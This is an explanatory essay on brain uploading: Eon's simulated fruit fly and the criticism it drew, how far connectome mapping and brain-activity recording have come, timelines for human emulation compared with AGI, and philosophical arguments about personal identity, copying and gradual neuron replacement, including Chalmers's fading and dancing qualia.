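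The model leaves out almost everything else about a neuron, including its shape and varied chemistry. It also cannot learn, because the strengths of its connections are fixed. Andregg acknowledged that the simulated fly cannot form long-term memories. But the model does surprisingly well within its limits. Shiu and his colleagues silenced most of the virtual brain so that it would not interfere with the feeding response, then stimulated the taste neurons that detect sugar. Activity spread through the connectome to the neurons involved in feeding, at rates that Schons describes as reasonably close to recordings from real flies.

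Andregg also claimed "91% behavior accuracy" for the uploaded fly, but neither his announcement nor the technical account explains what the figure measures. It can't mean that the virtual fly does 91% of what a real fly does, because Eon modelled only a handful of behaviours. It may refer to how often the published brain model's predictions agreed with experiments. That would be a respectable result for the brain model, but it would not measure the accuracy of the fly in the video.

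What Eon added was the connection between the brain model and NeuroMechFly, an existing virtual fly body with 87 joints. The two exchange information every 15 milliseconds of simulated time:

1. An event in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar, activates the matching sensory neurons in the brain model.
2. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds.
3. The program reads the activity of a few neurons, mostly descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain down to the body. It translates this activity into simple commands to walk forward, turn, groom or feed.
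4. Controllers in the virtual body carry out the command for 15 milliseconds. The movement changes what the fly senses, and the cycle begins again.

The brain model therefore controls only the fly's forward speed, through one type of descending neuron, and its steering, through two others. A controller that had already learned to imitate a walking fly moves the legs. A real fly has more than a thousand descending neurons. It also has a nerve cord, its equivalent of a spinal cord, in which some 15,000 neurons turn commands into coordinated movements. Eon modelled none of the nerve cord. The team also set by hand, somewhat arbitrarily, how strongly a given neuron's activity should affect, say, the speed of a turn. The flickering lights come from a separate model of the fly's visual system. Eon calls this activity "decorative" because it has little effect on what the fly does.

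### Why critics said it was not an upload

Kenneth Hayworth, an adviser to Eon, was one of the first people to object. He is president and co-founder of the Brain Preservation Foundation and hopes that people will eventually upload preserved brains. As Mindplex reported in *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*, he said that Eon had ignored his most important advice, which was not to claim an upload without very good evidence. Robin Hanson, the economist who replied to Chalmers, also advises Eon and reposted the comment. In a longer statement, Hayworth said that fly research most lacks a catalogue of how each type of neuron and synapse behaves, which he expects to take many more years, possibly decades, to produce. Without it, modellers have to use generic equations, as Shiu and his colleagues did.

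In *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, the Carboncopies Foundation, a nonprofit that supports brain emulation, argues that a virtual body with built-in controllers for walking and grooming can hide a brain model's failures. If the brain model sends a badly timed signal, the controllers still turn it into a normal step. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* illustrates this with a script of three rules: groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk forward. If this script replaced the whole connectome, the video would look much the same.

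Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, and her team connected the virtual fly body to a model of the nervous system of *C. elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons and no legs. They trained an artificial neural network, by trial and error, to translate the worm's neural activity into leg movements, and the fly walked. Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist at the Janelia Research Campus, thinks any random network connected to the body this way might produce a walking fly, according to The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*.

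How far this counts against Eon depends on how Eon built its fly. The Transmitter says Eon used the same kind of training, but Eon says it chose the links between brain and body by hand and used controllers trained to imitate flies. If Eon's account is right, the three-rule script is a closer comparison than the worm. The reviewers of Brunton's paper, *The digital sphinx*, agreed that she was right to challenge Eon's claim but criticised her experiment. She had not tested whether a random network would do as well as the worm's, and one reviewer pointed out that the worm's nervous system produces rhythms that might be useful for walking. So the experiment shows that a walking fly is poor evidence of a working fly brain, but not that the connectome in Eon's model contributes nothing.

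Eon conceded most of the facts. It wrote in its technical account that the results do not yet prove that structure alone can recover everything a fly does, and it described the virtual fly as a platform for research and demonstration. Shiu told The Transmitter that it was "not a full blown copy of a fly" and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model. Andregg did not withdraw the word "upload", saying that uploading has levels and is not all or nothing.

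Andregg's reply has some merit, since emulations can be more or less detailed and, if Parfit is right, what matters in survival also comes in degrees. A partial upload that kept half of someone's memories might be worth something to them because it preserved part of that particular person. But Eon has given no evidence that its fly remembers anything the original fly learned or shares any of the habits that distinguished the original from other flies. And if any model that uses real wiring is a partial upload, Shiu's model already was one in 2024, before it had a body.

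### What would count as uploading an animal

Zanichelli and colleagues' web edition, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, sets a minimum standard for calling a model an emulation. The model must include nearly all of the brain's neurons, follow an accurate connectome, represent different types of cell, and work at the speed at which neurons fire. Its neurons can be as simple as those in Eon's fly, whose brain model comes fairly close to the standard and falls short most clearly on the types of cell. A model could meet the standard and still be a very inaccurate emulation, because the standard covers only what sort of model it is.

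To show that an emulation is accurate, researchers would have to look inside it. A real fly has a kind of internal compass, a patch of neural activity that moves as the fly turns, and an uploaded fly should have one that works the same way. A hungry upload should respond to food differently from one that has just eaten. Switching off the same group of neurons in the model and in living flies should have matching effects. The model should also outperform a copy with its connections shuffled at random, since otherwise there would be no reason to credit the connectome with the result.

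A model could pass all of these tests and still be a generic fly. To count as an upload of one particular fly, it would have to preserve something that fly did not share with others. Experimenters might train one fly to avoid a smell, leave a second untrained, and scan both. If only the first fly's upload avoided the smell, that would be evidence that uploading can preserve a memory. Nobody has reported such a result for Eon's fly.

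### From flies to people

The table gives each brain's size and the largest part of it that researchers have mapped at the level of synapses, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. The dates are estimates by Schons.

| | Fruit fly | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | About 140,000 | About 70 million | About 86 billion |
| Brain volume (mm³) | 0.04 | 420–460 | 1–1.5 million |
| Largest map | Whole brain | 1 mm³ | About 1 mm³, with 104 neurons fully checked |
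| First good emulation | In three to eight years | 2030s | Late 2040s |

Mapping has improved fastest. The first worm connectome, published in 1986, cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, while recent projects on small animals cost about $100 per neuron. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research foundation, estimated that mapping a mouse brain would take up to 17 years, with imaging costing $200–300 million and human correction of the tracing another $7–21 billion. Schons now thinks it could take about five years and cost $100 million, although elsewhere in the same essay he puts the first mouse connectome in the low hundreds of millions. He cites improvements in tissue expansion, a method from the nonprofit E11 Bio that marks each neuron with its own combination of proteins, and a Google program called PATHFINDER that cuts the human correction work by a factor of about 80.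 Nobody has yet completed such a project, so these figures are estimates, but most of the cost in the 2023 estimate was human labour, which software is now replacing.

A human brain has more than a thousand times as many neurons as a mouse brain. By simple extrapolation, Schons estimates that the first human connectome would cost about $100 billion. The LessWrong memo gives a similar figure for electron microscopes, but only about $4 billion for a version of the expansion method that uses existing techniques that nobody has yet combined. That version would need about 16,000 microscopes to finish in one year.

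Recording brain activity is much further behind than mapping. No one has recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once while telling them apart. The best attempts cover about 80% of the brain of a larval zebrafish and about half the neurons of a worm. In mice, researchers can record about a million neurons some 20 times a second, or 20 million measurements a second. Schons calculates that a complete recording of a human brain would need 17.2 trillion measurements a second, 860,000 times as many. Zanichelli and colleagues think physical limits will keep whole-brain recording in mammals extremely difficult for the foreseeable future, because unlike mapping, it has to be done in a living brain. A human upload would therefore depend on the unsolved problem of inferring what neurons do from what they look like.

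Lack of computing power is a smaller obstacle than lack of data about the brain's wiring. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in China used 14,000 graphics processors to simulate 86 billion simplified neurons, about as many as in a human brain. The model ran at 1/120th of real speed. But the researchers had to guess most of the wiring from an MRI scan of one researcher's brain, and the scan was far too coarse to show single cells, so the model could not be a copy of that person's brain.

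### When a human emulation might arrive

Forecasts vary widely, and at least one prominent one has failed. In 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram promised a computer simulation of a human brain within ten years, according to Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*. Sandberg and Bostrom thought emulation should be possible before the middle of the century. Tech Brew (2019) quoted Randal Koene, chairman of Carboncopies, as saying he would be astonished to see even a simple mouse upload within 20 years, and equally astonished if nobody had emulated a human brain within a century.

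Schons's date of the late 2040s is explicitly optimistic and assumes that researchers first succeed with a small animal. He estimates that the project would cost tens of billions of dollars, but says it could easily cost ten times more and take 20 to 50 years longer. The Allen Institute, in *How far are we from a human brain simulation* (2026), also says that a human emulation is probably a few decades away, but one of the institute's scientists co-wrote the State of Brain Emulation report, so this is not independent support. Sandberg's median forecast for the technology is 2064, according to *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?*, while Hayworth thinks that uploading a human will take many decades and perhaps centuries. Wissner-Gross said in March that people would be able to move their minds to the cloud in 5 to 10 years, according to TBPN's *Dr. Alex Wissner-Gross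 on the first multi-behavior fruit fly brain upload* (2026). His company was raising money at the time, and nobody has yet produced a complete map of a mouse's brain.

Schons's estimate is also not a date for uploading a particular person. He expects researchers to combine data from many brains, so the first human emulations will not have any one person's memories and character. These emulations could be scientifically valuable, but no one could survive as one of them.

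The memo's author adds that most existing models hold the strength of every connection fixed. Such an emulation might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it could not learn or form new memories. To last longer, it would need the rules by which experience changes a brain over hours and days, and those rules depend on chemistry that nobody has measured on the necessary scale. Antidepressants, hormones and lack of sleep all affect people partly through this chemistry. The author therefore suspects that an emulation with slightly wrong rules would resemble a person after long use of a drug, recognisably similar but with a different temperament and way of learning. On a psychological theory of survival, this would be a partial loss of the person, and it might not show until months after the scan had destroyed their brain.

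### Which comes first, uploading or superintelligent AI?

The memo's author expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can, within 20 years and probably within 5 to 10. Others expect it sooner. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, saw a roughly 60% chance that an AI system would build its own successor with no human involvement by the end of 2028. In July, the community forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus was that the first general AI system would arrive in October 2032. On any of these forecasts, AI would reach these milestones long before Schons's date for a human emulation.

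Slower forecasts make the order less certain. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in June 2026, reports that a panel of experts gave a median chance of 80% that most of them would agree AGI exists before 2100. If AGI arrives by then, the experts' median date is 2050, and the median among forecasters with strong records is 2047. This is about when Schons thinks a human emulation might arrive if all goes well, but long before the end of his range. For uploading to come first, AI progress would have to be slow and neuroscience would have to go well. Even then, the first emulation would have to be of a particular person, and somebody would have to make it superintelligent.

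A large increase in funding for emulation might not change whether emulation or AI comes first. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that researchers are very unlikely to emulate a whole brain without first learning to emulate parts of one. What they learned about how brains think could help people build AI, which would not require reproducing anyone's brain exactly.

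If AI does come first, it could help with uploading, but the memo's author thinks the help would be limited. Very capable AI could trace neurons and design experiments almost for free, but it could not make brain cells grow faster in a dish or chemicals soak into tissue sooner. The author allows 3 to 12 months to work out the rules that neurons follow, 2 to 4 months to test the method on mice and 2 to 4 months to scan a human, which adds up to 7 to 20 months if the steps happen one after another. These estimates are rough, and the author used an AI model extensively to make them. They also describe what would be possible if someone spent billions of dollars on uploading, and a society with superintelligent machines might have other priorities.

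The first uploads might not keep up with AI. Although transistors are a billion times faster than neurons, as Andregg points out, an emulation needs an enormous number of them to do the work of one neuron, and its many processors spend much of their time waiting for data from one another. The memo estimates that an early human emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 of the processors that AI companies use, cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour to run, and think at most about five times as fast as a person. Later hardware could improve on this, but AI would run on it too, probably at a much lower cost.

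This is a problem for Chalmers's advice to approach superintelligence through human-based systems first. According to the memo, early emulations could make much difference to safety only if governments agreed to halt AI development worldwide and maintained the halt until the technology was ready, which seems unlikely. Chalmers's argument for integration still holds, because people could upload themselves later with the machines' help. But they would first have to live as the machines' inferiors, which integration was supposed to spare them, and they would depend on the machines' goodwill to escape that position.

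## Copying a person while the original lives on

The scanning methods that neuroscientists use on flies and mice destroy the brain, so no original would remain to dispute an upload's claim to be the same person. A scanner that worked from outside the skull would leave the original alive. Chalmers uses a case of this kind to set out an argument that destructive uploading kills people, even if the upload is conscious and the technicians make no mistakes.

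Suppose technicians uploaded Dave yesterday without harming his brain. There are now two conscious beings. Chalmers calls the one with Dave's old brain and body BioDave, and the upload DigiDave. Both remember Dave's childhood and lying down in the scanner. BioDave will naturally think that he is the original and that DigiDave is at best a copy. DigiDave presumably has some rights, but it seems natural that BioDave should keep Dave's friends and possessions. The obvious reason is that only BioDave is Dave.

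The pessimist then argues:

1. If the technicians leave Dave's brain alive, DigiDave is not Dave.
2. If DigiDave is not Dave when the brain survives, he is not Dave when the technicians destroy it.
3. So when the technicians destroy the brain, DigiDave is not Dave.

The technicians make DigiDave from the same scan whether or not they destroy the original, and it is hard to see how destroying the original, which is separate from DigiDave, could turn DigiDave into Dave. If it could not, destructive uploading kills Dave and leaves a digital twin in his place.

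The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci makes much the same argument in his reply to Chalmers in the same book. John Danaher, reviewing the exchange for the think tank IEET, quotes Pigliucci as asking how we can avoid calling destructive uploading suicide or murder if it differs from nondestructive uploading only in destroying the original. Danaher objects that this adds nothing to what Chalmers had already said.

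Pigliucci's talk of murder does draw attention to timing, though. If the technicians scan Dave on Monday and kill BioDave on Friday, they have killed someone on any theory, because BioDave has had four days of life that DigiDave knows nothing about. If the scan itself destroys the brain, BioDave never lives those four days. The two procedures have the same end result, as Pigliucci says, but only the first kills a person who has begun to live separately from the upload. An optimist can therefore condemn the killing on Friday without condemning destructive uploading.

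### Could destroying the brain make a difference?

An optimist who accepts a closest-continuer theory will reject the second premise, because DigiDave becomes Dave's closest continuer if the technicians destroy the brain. On this theory, as with the teletransporter, survival depends on something outside the survivor.

The closest-continuer theory can have strange results. Suppose the technicians tell DigiDave that they destroyed the brain, but one of them has secretly kept it alive in another city. DigiDave believes that he is Dave, but on this theory he is wrong, and he could not discover the mistake from anything in his own life. If the hidden brain dies a year later, a defender of the theory also has to say whether DigiDave becomes Dave at that moment. In his commentary for IEET, Danaher takes the reply as a sign of how odd the theory is.

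But the pessimist's second premise also has an unwelcome consequence if we apply the same reasoning to the divided brain. When both of a man's hemispheres survive in new bodies, Lefty is not the man. If other people's existence can make no difference, Lefty is not the man even when the surgeons destroy the other hemisphere. Yet anyone who thinks the man would survive as Lefty in that case, and who doesn't accept Lewis's view that there were two people all along, already allows identity to depend on whether there is a rival.

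The pessimist can reply that Lefty has a piece of the man's living brain and DigiDave does not. This is a real difference, but if DigiDave fails to be Dave because he lacks Dave's brain, he would fail whether or not BioDave existed, and the pessimist has to defend the biological theory instead of relying on the case of two Daves. If he fails because BioDave has a better claim to be Dave, the objection doesn't apply to destructive uploading, which leaves no BioDave. The argument is therefore much less decisive than it looks, although it remains a fair challenge to anyone who thinks an upload would be Dave in the strict sense.

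### Could both of them be Dave?

The optimist could instead reject the first premise and hold that DigiDave is Dave even while BioDave is alive. But BioDave has at least as good a claim to be Dave, so he would have to be Dave too. BioDave and DigiDave would then have to be the same person, as with Lefty and Righty, even though BioDave may be at home with a cold while DigiDave walks along a virtual beach.

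Michael Cerullo tries to avoid this conclusion with a theory he calls psychological branching identity. He argues that people considering uploading want to know whether their consciousness will continue, and that it can continue in more than one later self. He cautiously suggests that half of the original's psychological structure is enough for a branch. Under this theory, Dave's consciousness continues in both BioDave and DigiDave, who then grow into different people, and neither is more truly Dave than the other. Cerullo admits that this is hard to imagine, but compares it to a fourth dimension of space, which is also hard to imagine but can be described mathematically.

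The comparison with geometry only partly helps Cerullo, because four-dimensional geometry is consistent and the claim that two different people are both numerically identical to Dave is not. He avoids the contradiction by using "identity" to mean continuity of consciousness rather than being one and the same thing. That brings him close to Parfit. The main difference is that Cerullo says a stream of consciousness continues along each branch. Many people hope for this, but it's hard to say what it adds, because DigiDave would remember Dave's life and feel that he had just woken up from the scan whether or not Dave's stream had continued in him.

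Another way to allow branching uses the distinction between types and tokens. The word "noon" contains two tokens, or instances, of one letter type, *o*. *Branching Is Not a Bug; It's a Feature* rejects Lewis's view of fission and uses this distinction to explain how a person could branch. On such an account, BioDave and DigiDave could be two tokens of one type, so both could be Dave in one sense without being each other. This is consistent, but it requires thinking of a person as something that can have many instances, like a letter or a novel.

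### Faxing a person

Jonah Goldwater argues in *Uploads, Faxes, and You* (2021) that anyone who believes in uploading has to think of people in this way. He recalls wondering as a child how a sheet of paper could travel down a telephone line from his father's fax machine, and why it was still there afterwards. The machine sends only instructions for printing a second sheet with the same marks, so the original stays where it is. Uploading a video from a phone works the same way, which is why the video is still on the phone. Goldwater therefore argues that technicians could upload Dave only if Dave is the information in his brain and not the brain that stores it.

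Goldwater compares a novelist and a painter who want their work to survive. The novelist can be content if new copies replace the old ones, because any copy of a novel is as good as any other, but the painter can't, because even a perfect copy of a painting is not the painting. Goldwater explains that a novel is an abstract object, which can exist in many places at once, while a painting is a particular thing. If Dave is like a painting, DigiDave is a forgery, but if Dave is like a novel, then DigiDave, BioDave and every further copy are all Dave.

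Goldwater doesn't say which of the two Dave is like, but he argues that the leading theories of personal identity, including those based on memory, all treat people as particular things. The memory-based theories allow memories to move to a new body, but that doesn't mean they support uploading. Moving a brain to a new body is like posting a letter, while uploading is like faxing one, which only produces a copy. According to The New Atlantis, the philosopher Patrick Hopkins makes the related complaint that people who hope to transfer themselves to a computer treat the mind dualistically, which is inconsistent with their own materialism.

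Parfit objected to thinking of Dave as a novel because we couldn't love an abstract type as we love a person, and Olson objected that abstract objects don't do anything. Goldwater answers that people do love symphonies, that authors can revise a novel, and that an abstract person could act through whichever body carried the information. I would suggest a worse problem on the pessimist's behalf. A novel loses nothing when one copy burns, so Dave would lose nothing if BioDave died while DigiDave was still running, but a dying BioDave is unlikely to find this convincing. The two would also stop being copies of the same text as soon as they had different experiences, and it's unclear how different they could become before they were different novels.

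Optimists who follow Parfit, however, can accept the fax comparison without giving up their view. They can agree that a scanner transmits only information about Dave, and that Dave himself never goes anywhere. They think it is enough that this information causes someone to exist later with Dave's memories, character and plans. Goldwater deliberately leaves this view aside because his subject is identity, not what matters in survival.

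### Treating the copy as fission

Optimists can follow Parfit and treat the harmless scan as a case of fission. Dave is then identical to neither BioDave nor DigiDave, but he survives as both, in the sense that he has the relation to each that matters in survival. The optimist can accept the pessimist's whole argument, since it concerns identity, and deny only that Dave has therefore suffered anything as bad as death.

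Chalmers considers this the optimist's best reply. He says little about why, but the weaknesses of the other replies suggest a reason. Fission doesn't make BioDave and DigiDave the same person, or make what Dave cares about depend on somebody else's fate, because his relation to DigiDave is the same whether or not his brain survives.

Danaher thinks it is quite a stretch to call this fission, because BioDave is the original Dave with a new name. He is right that this case is less symmetrical than the divided brain, in which each survivor gets one hemisphere. But suppose the technicians destroy the brain and run the upload on two computers. Neither upload has a better claim to be Dave than the other, so if Dave survives at all, he survives as both. If they leave the brain alive, there is also a successor who has everything the uploads have plus the original brain. Renaming him doesn't settle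 whether the brain gives him a better claim to be what Dave was hoping for, which biological and psychological theories have long disagreed about.

An optimist who doesn't want to give up identity could adopt Lewis's view instead. On that view, BioDave and DigiDave were already two people when they lay down in the scanner, and both survived. Parfit, in *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters*, compares this to claiming that East and West Germany were already different nations before 1945.

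His more serious objection is that before Lefty and Righty separate, each is psychologically continuous with the other's future. If BioDave dies soon after the scan and DigiDave lives for centuries, BioDave had what matters on the view that it is psychological continuity, but not on the view that it is identity, because DigiDave is a different person. Lewis wanted to hold that continuity and identity both matter and never conflict, but they conflict in this case.

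Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"*, replies that this misdescribes what BioDave could have wanted. Before the scan, the two men shared every thought, so neither could wish for his own survival alone. The most they could wish was "let us survive", which could mean either of two things:

- *The weak wish:* let at least one of us survive.
- *The strong wish:* let all of us survive.

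If their only wish had been the strong one, DigiDave would not have got what he wanted either, even though he has lived for centuries. Lewis therefore concludes that they must have had mainly the weak wish, which DigiDave's survival satisfies for both of them.

Lewis illustrates the weak wish with a kind of survival insurance from a novel by Justin Leiber. A company records your mind from time to time, and if you have a fatal accident, it plays the latest recording into the blank brain of a new body. He says that if this would more or less satisfy you, or if your only objection is to the new body, your desire to survive is mainly the weak one.

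His reply works only up to the moment of recording. After that, BioDave has thoughts of his own. If he falls off a cliff on Friday, he can wish that he himself would survive, and not just one of the two, and Monday's recording won't make that happen. The insurance is therefore more attractive to him on Monday than on Friday, and how much more may depend on the recording's age. Patients on some sedatives stay awake and talk but never remember it, and hardly anyone thinks of this as dying. Losing the four days since Monday would be worse. If the recording were ten years old, and BioDave had raised a child since, the new person would not know the child, and the insurance would offer BioDave very little.

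Parfit's view can explain why an old recording is worth less, but only if BioDave and DigiDave don't count as each other's survivors. He says they don't, because continuity has to run in one direction through time. But *Fission, sameness, and survival* argues that relation R, as Parfit himself specifies it, also holds between the branches. If so, BioDave would survive a fall from the cliff as DigiDave, even if they had been apart for years. Most people would not call that survival, so Parfit would have to revise his account of relation R.

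### Who owns the house?

Chalmers admits that the fission reply raises uncomfortable questions about whether DigiDave has the same rights as BioDave. Most people would give all of Dave's rights to BioDave because he is Dave. If Dave survives equally well as both, that is no longer a reason to favor BioDave.

Property may be the easiest part to settle, because Dave can plan ahead. Suppose he signs an agreement before the scan that BioDave will keep the house. DigiDave remembers signing it, and if his relation to Dave is close enough to give him a claim on the house, it is close enough to bind him to Dave's promise. Dave can't make such an agreement if he doesn't know about the scan, as when someone copies him in his sleep. A court might then divide the property, or leave the house with BioDave and make whoever ran the scanner pay DigiDave.

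Marriage is harder because it involves a spouse who was not copied. Dave's wife married one man, and the two Daves could not agree between themselves to make her live with both or to choose for her. Political rights are another problem, because if every copy of Dave had a vote, a rich party could win elections by uploading each of its supporters a thousand times. Whatever philosophers concluded about identity, lawmakers would need to limit either copying or the rights of copies.

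They would also have to decide who bears guilt for crimes committed before the scan. Suppose Dave robbed a bank before he was scanned. If only someone identical to the robber can deserve punishment, and identity can't branch, then neither BioDave nor DigiDave deserves any, and criminals could escape punishment by having themselves copied. It seems more plausible that both are responsible for the robbery. But if DigiDave inherits Dave's guilt, it is hard to deny that he also has some claim to what Dave earned honestly.

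None of these problems is good evidence that Dave didn't survive as DigiDave. If a sailor comes home years after a shipwreck to find his wife remarried and his house sold by his heirs, the courts may have trouble deciding who gets what, but that doesn't show that he died. Dave's problems do give him a practical reason to avoid being copied while his brain is alive. They don't arise if the scan destroys the brain and the technicians run only one upload, though then he has to trust that the optimists are right. Chalmers leans towards optimism about destructive uploading, but he is unsure enough that he would hesitate to do it.

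### Uploading without a second Dave

If technicians replaced Dave's brain a little at a time and discarded the old parts, there would never be two Daves unless they made a second one on purpose, for instance by building an extra copy along the way. The argument from nondestructive uploading starts from a surviving original who makes the upload look like a copy, and ordinary gradual uploading leaves no separate original. In his review for IEET, Danaher also criticizes Pigliucci for ignoring gradual uploading, the kind Chalmers thinks people could survive.

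The fax comparison doesn't apply to gradual uploading either. Goldwater says that gradual uploading isn't uploading. If someone replaced a sheet of paper bit by bit, nobody would have received a fax. By the same reasoning, a Dave with an artificial brain would be a cyborg and not an upload, and his survival wouldn't require anyone to transmit him anywhere. Goldwater means this as a criticism of Chalmers's terminology and of the conclusions Chalmers draws about instant uploading. But someone who accepts everything Goldwater says about faxes can still believe that Dave would survive having his brain replaced. To show that he wouldn't, a pessimist would have to find something that Dave loses in the process, such as his consciousness.

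## Replacing a brain neuron by neuron, and whether consciousness lasts

If Dave's experiences disappeared along with his neurons, gradual replacement would be no better for him than death, even if his friends never noticed a change. Chalmers argues that Dave's experiences would last. He concludes that consciousness depends on how the parts of a system affect one another, not on what they are made of, so an upload could be conscious too. The argument assumes artificial parts that do exactly what neurons do. Some objections are to the argument itself, but others are really doubts about whether anyone could make such parts.

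### The procedure

In the most widely discussed method of gradual uploading, which Chalmers calls nanotransfer, tiny robots learn to simulate neurons and then replace them. Each robot also has to learn which other neurons its neuron connects to. When it replaces the neuron, it might leave the cell's receptors and outputs in place and send the processing between them to a computer by radio. It then moves to another neuron and repeats the process, until no neurons are left. The whole replacement could take hours or years. If a robot needed an hour for each neuron, about ten million robots working nonstop could replace all 86 billion in a year.

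The roboticist Hans Moravec had described a similar operation in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. In *After Life*, an article adapted from the book, Moravec (1989) imagines a patient who stays awake while a robot surgeon rests a hand on his exposed brain. Microscopic instruments in the hand map the top few millimetres and pick up the neurons' signals. The surgeon writes a program that models this tissue, runs it on a nearby computer, and adjusts it until its signals match the tissue's almost perfectly. While the patient holds down a button, electrodes override the tissue and feed the program's output to the rest of his brain. He presses and releases the button a few times and should feel no difference. Once the patient is satisfied, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the tissue, and moves down to the next layer. Eventually the skull is empty, and the surgeon connects the computer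 to a new body.

Moravec takes it for granted that a patient who notices no difference has lost nothing. Chalmers tries to show why we should believe this.

### What surgeons can replace today

Nobody has done anything like this to a human brain. The most successful neural implants replace cells in the sense organs. A cochlear implant turns sound into electrical pulses on up to two dozen electrodes, which stimulate the auditory nerve in place of thousands of lost hair cells in the inner ear. More than a million people have received one. Retinal implants do the same for lost light-sensing cells. In a trial reported in 2025, a chip with 378 pixels improved the eyesight of about 80% of the patients who completed the first year. These devices are far cruder than the cells they replace. Many people with cochlear implants, for example, follow speech well but find that music sounds poor.

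An experimental memory implant is closer to what Moravec imagined. In 2018 American researchers reported tests on epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in the hippocampus, a region the brain needs to form memories. They trained a computer model to predict the firing of one group of neurons there from the firing of another, then supplied the predicted pattern through the electrodes while the patients memorised pictures. The patients' memory for the pictures improved by about a third. The implant assisted the living tissue but did not replace any of it.

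Electronic substitutes for single neurons exist only for circuits much simpler than the human brain. In 2000 researchers in San Diego connected an electronic neuron to lobster nerve cells that had lost their normal rhythm, and the rhythm returned. The cells belonged to a circuit of about a dozen neurons that moves part of the lobster's stomach.

Jean Hébert, a neuroscientist in New York, proposes to remove small pieces of ageing cortex, the brain's outer layer, and graft in young tissue, slowly enough for the rest of the brain to adapt. In 2023 his group reported that cells from mouse embryos, grafted into damaged cortex in adult mice, had grown into several types of neuron, sent connections to other areas, and responded when the mice saw something. In 2024 ARPA-H, a US government agency that funds high-risk medical research, hired him to lead a programme on repairing the cortex. His method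 is almost the reverse of nanotransfer, which keeps what each neuron does but changes its material. The grafts are made of brain tissue, but their neurons lack the connections that the old ones had formed over a lifetime. Whatever those connections stored is lost unless other parts of the brain also hold it.

### The fading-qualia argument

Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the look of red or the throb of a headache. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) first supposes that biological theorists are right that consciousness depends on a brain's biology. A robot could then have a silicon brain with the same functional organization as his own but feel nothing.

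He imagines a series of people between himself and this robot. In the first, a chip has replaced one neuron. It converts incoming electrical and chemical signals into digital ones, computes what the neuron would have done, and converts the result back. In the next, chips have replaced two neighbouring neurons and can signal each other directly. The silicon regions grow from case to case until no neurons are left. Everyone in the series behaves the same way, because each chip responds to its inputs exactly as the original cell would have.

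Suppose Chalmers, the robot and all the beings between them are watching basketball in a noisy crowd, each with a headache, and the players wear bright red and yellow. Chalmers experiences all of this vividly and the robot experiences none of it, so consciousness must either vanish suddenly or fade somewhere between them.

If consciousness vanishes suddenly, replacing some region of the brain is enough to take someone from full consciousness to none. But surgeons could replace that region in ten smaller stages. Consciousness would then either fade over the ten stages or vanish at one of them, and the surgeons could divide that stage by ten too. Eleven rounds of this lead from a whole brain to a single neuron. Chalmers would divide the neuron in the same way, until swapping a few molecules makes the difference between vividly experiencing a basketball game and experiencing nothing. By swapping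 those molecules back and forth, surgeons could turn someone's entire experience on and off without any sign of it in what the person said or did.

Small causes sometimes have large effects, as when a slight push starts an avalanche. Chalmers replies that such an effect, however steep, still passes through intermediate values, and that every fundamental law we know of is continuous in this way. So even a steep decline in consciousness would be a case of fading.

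Chalmers imagines Joe, who is in the middle of the series and whose consciousness has partly faded. Joe sees dull pink where Chalmers sees bright red, hears the roar of the crowd as a distant rumble, and feels his headache as a slight twinge. But he exclaims about the bright uniforms, complains about the noise, and says he can see many shades of red that in fact all look the same to him. He is sincere, because the processes that form his judgements work just as they do in Chalmers. Joe is awake, rational and attentive, yet wrong about almost everything he is experiencing.

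When consciousness fades in ordinary life, as when we fall asleep, our abilities fade too, and a drowsy person doesn't usually insist that he is wide awake and having intense experiences. Joe, however, can still tell apart every wavelength of light that Chalmers can. Nobody has ever met a rational person as wrong about their own mind as Joe would be if his experiences had faded, and Chalmers thinks it much more likely that they are as vivid as Joe says. If consciousness neither vanishes suddenly nor fades, it lasts to the end of the series, and the robot is conscious.

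Chalmers says that this makes his opponents' view implausible but doesn't disprove it. They could accept that people like Joe are possible, but they would then also have to accept a large gap between what people experience and what they believe they experience.

### The dancing-qualia argument

The robot might be conscious but have different experiences, such as seeing blue where Chalmers sees red. The fading-qualia argument can't rule this out. People in the middle of the series might see purple, but their experiences would still be as vivid and varied as they claimed. Chalmers therefore adds a second argument:

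1. Suppose the robot sees blue where Chalmers sees red. Compare the people in the series with 10% of their brains replaced, 20%, and so on. The change from red to blue is too great to consist of ten changes that nobody could notice, so somewhere two neighbours have noticeably different experiences. Their brains differ by only a tenth.
2. Surgeons take the silicon circuit that makes up this difference and install a copy of it in the neighbour who still has neurons there. The copy receives the same inputs as his own tissue, and a switch decides which of the two affects the rest of his brain.
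3. He looks at a red apple, and someone flips the switch. He now has the same working brain as his neighbour, so the apple should look different to him, perhaps blue. If someone flips the switch back and forth, the two colours should "dance" before his eyes.
4. But the rest of his brain receives the same signals in both positions. He doesn't jump, say anything, or even think that something odd has happened.

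Chalmers finds this even harder to believe than Joe's errors, because the change is large and sudden and happens while the man is looking at it. He adds that if such changes were possible, they could be happening to us now. The molecules in our neurons change constantly while the neurons go on doing the same job, and we assume our experience stays the same because we would notice a change.

The argument doesn't rule out differences too slight to notice, such as a marginally darker red. The circuit also has to be fairly small, because switching half of someone's brain might create a new person, who couldn't be expected to notice a change. A circuit from a much faster brain wouldn't work in a slower one, but the surgeons could slow it down for the experiment.

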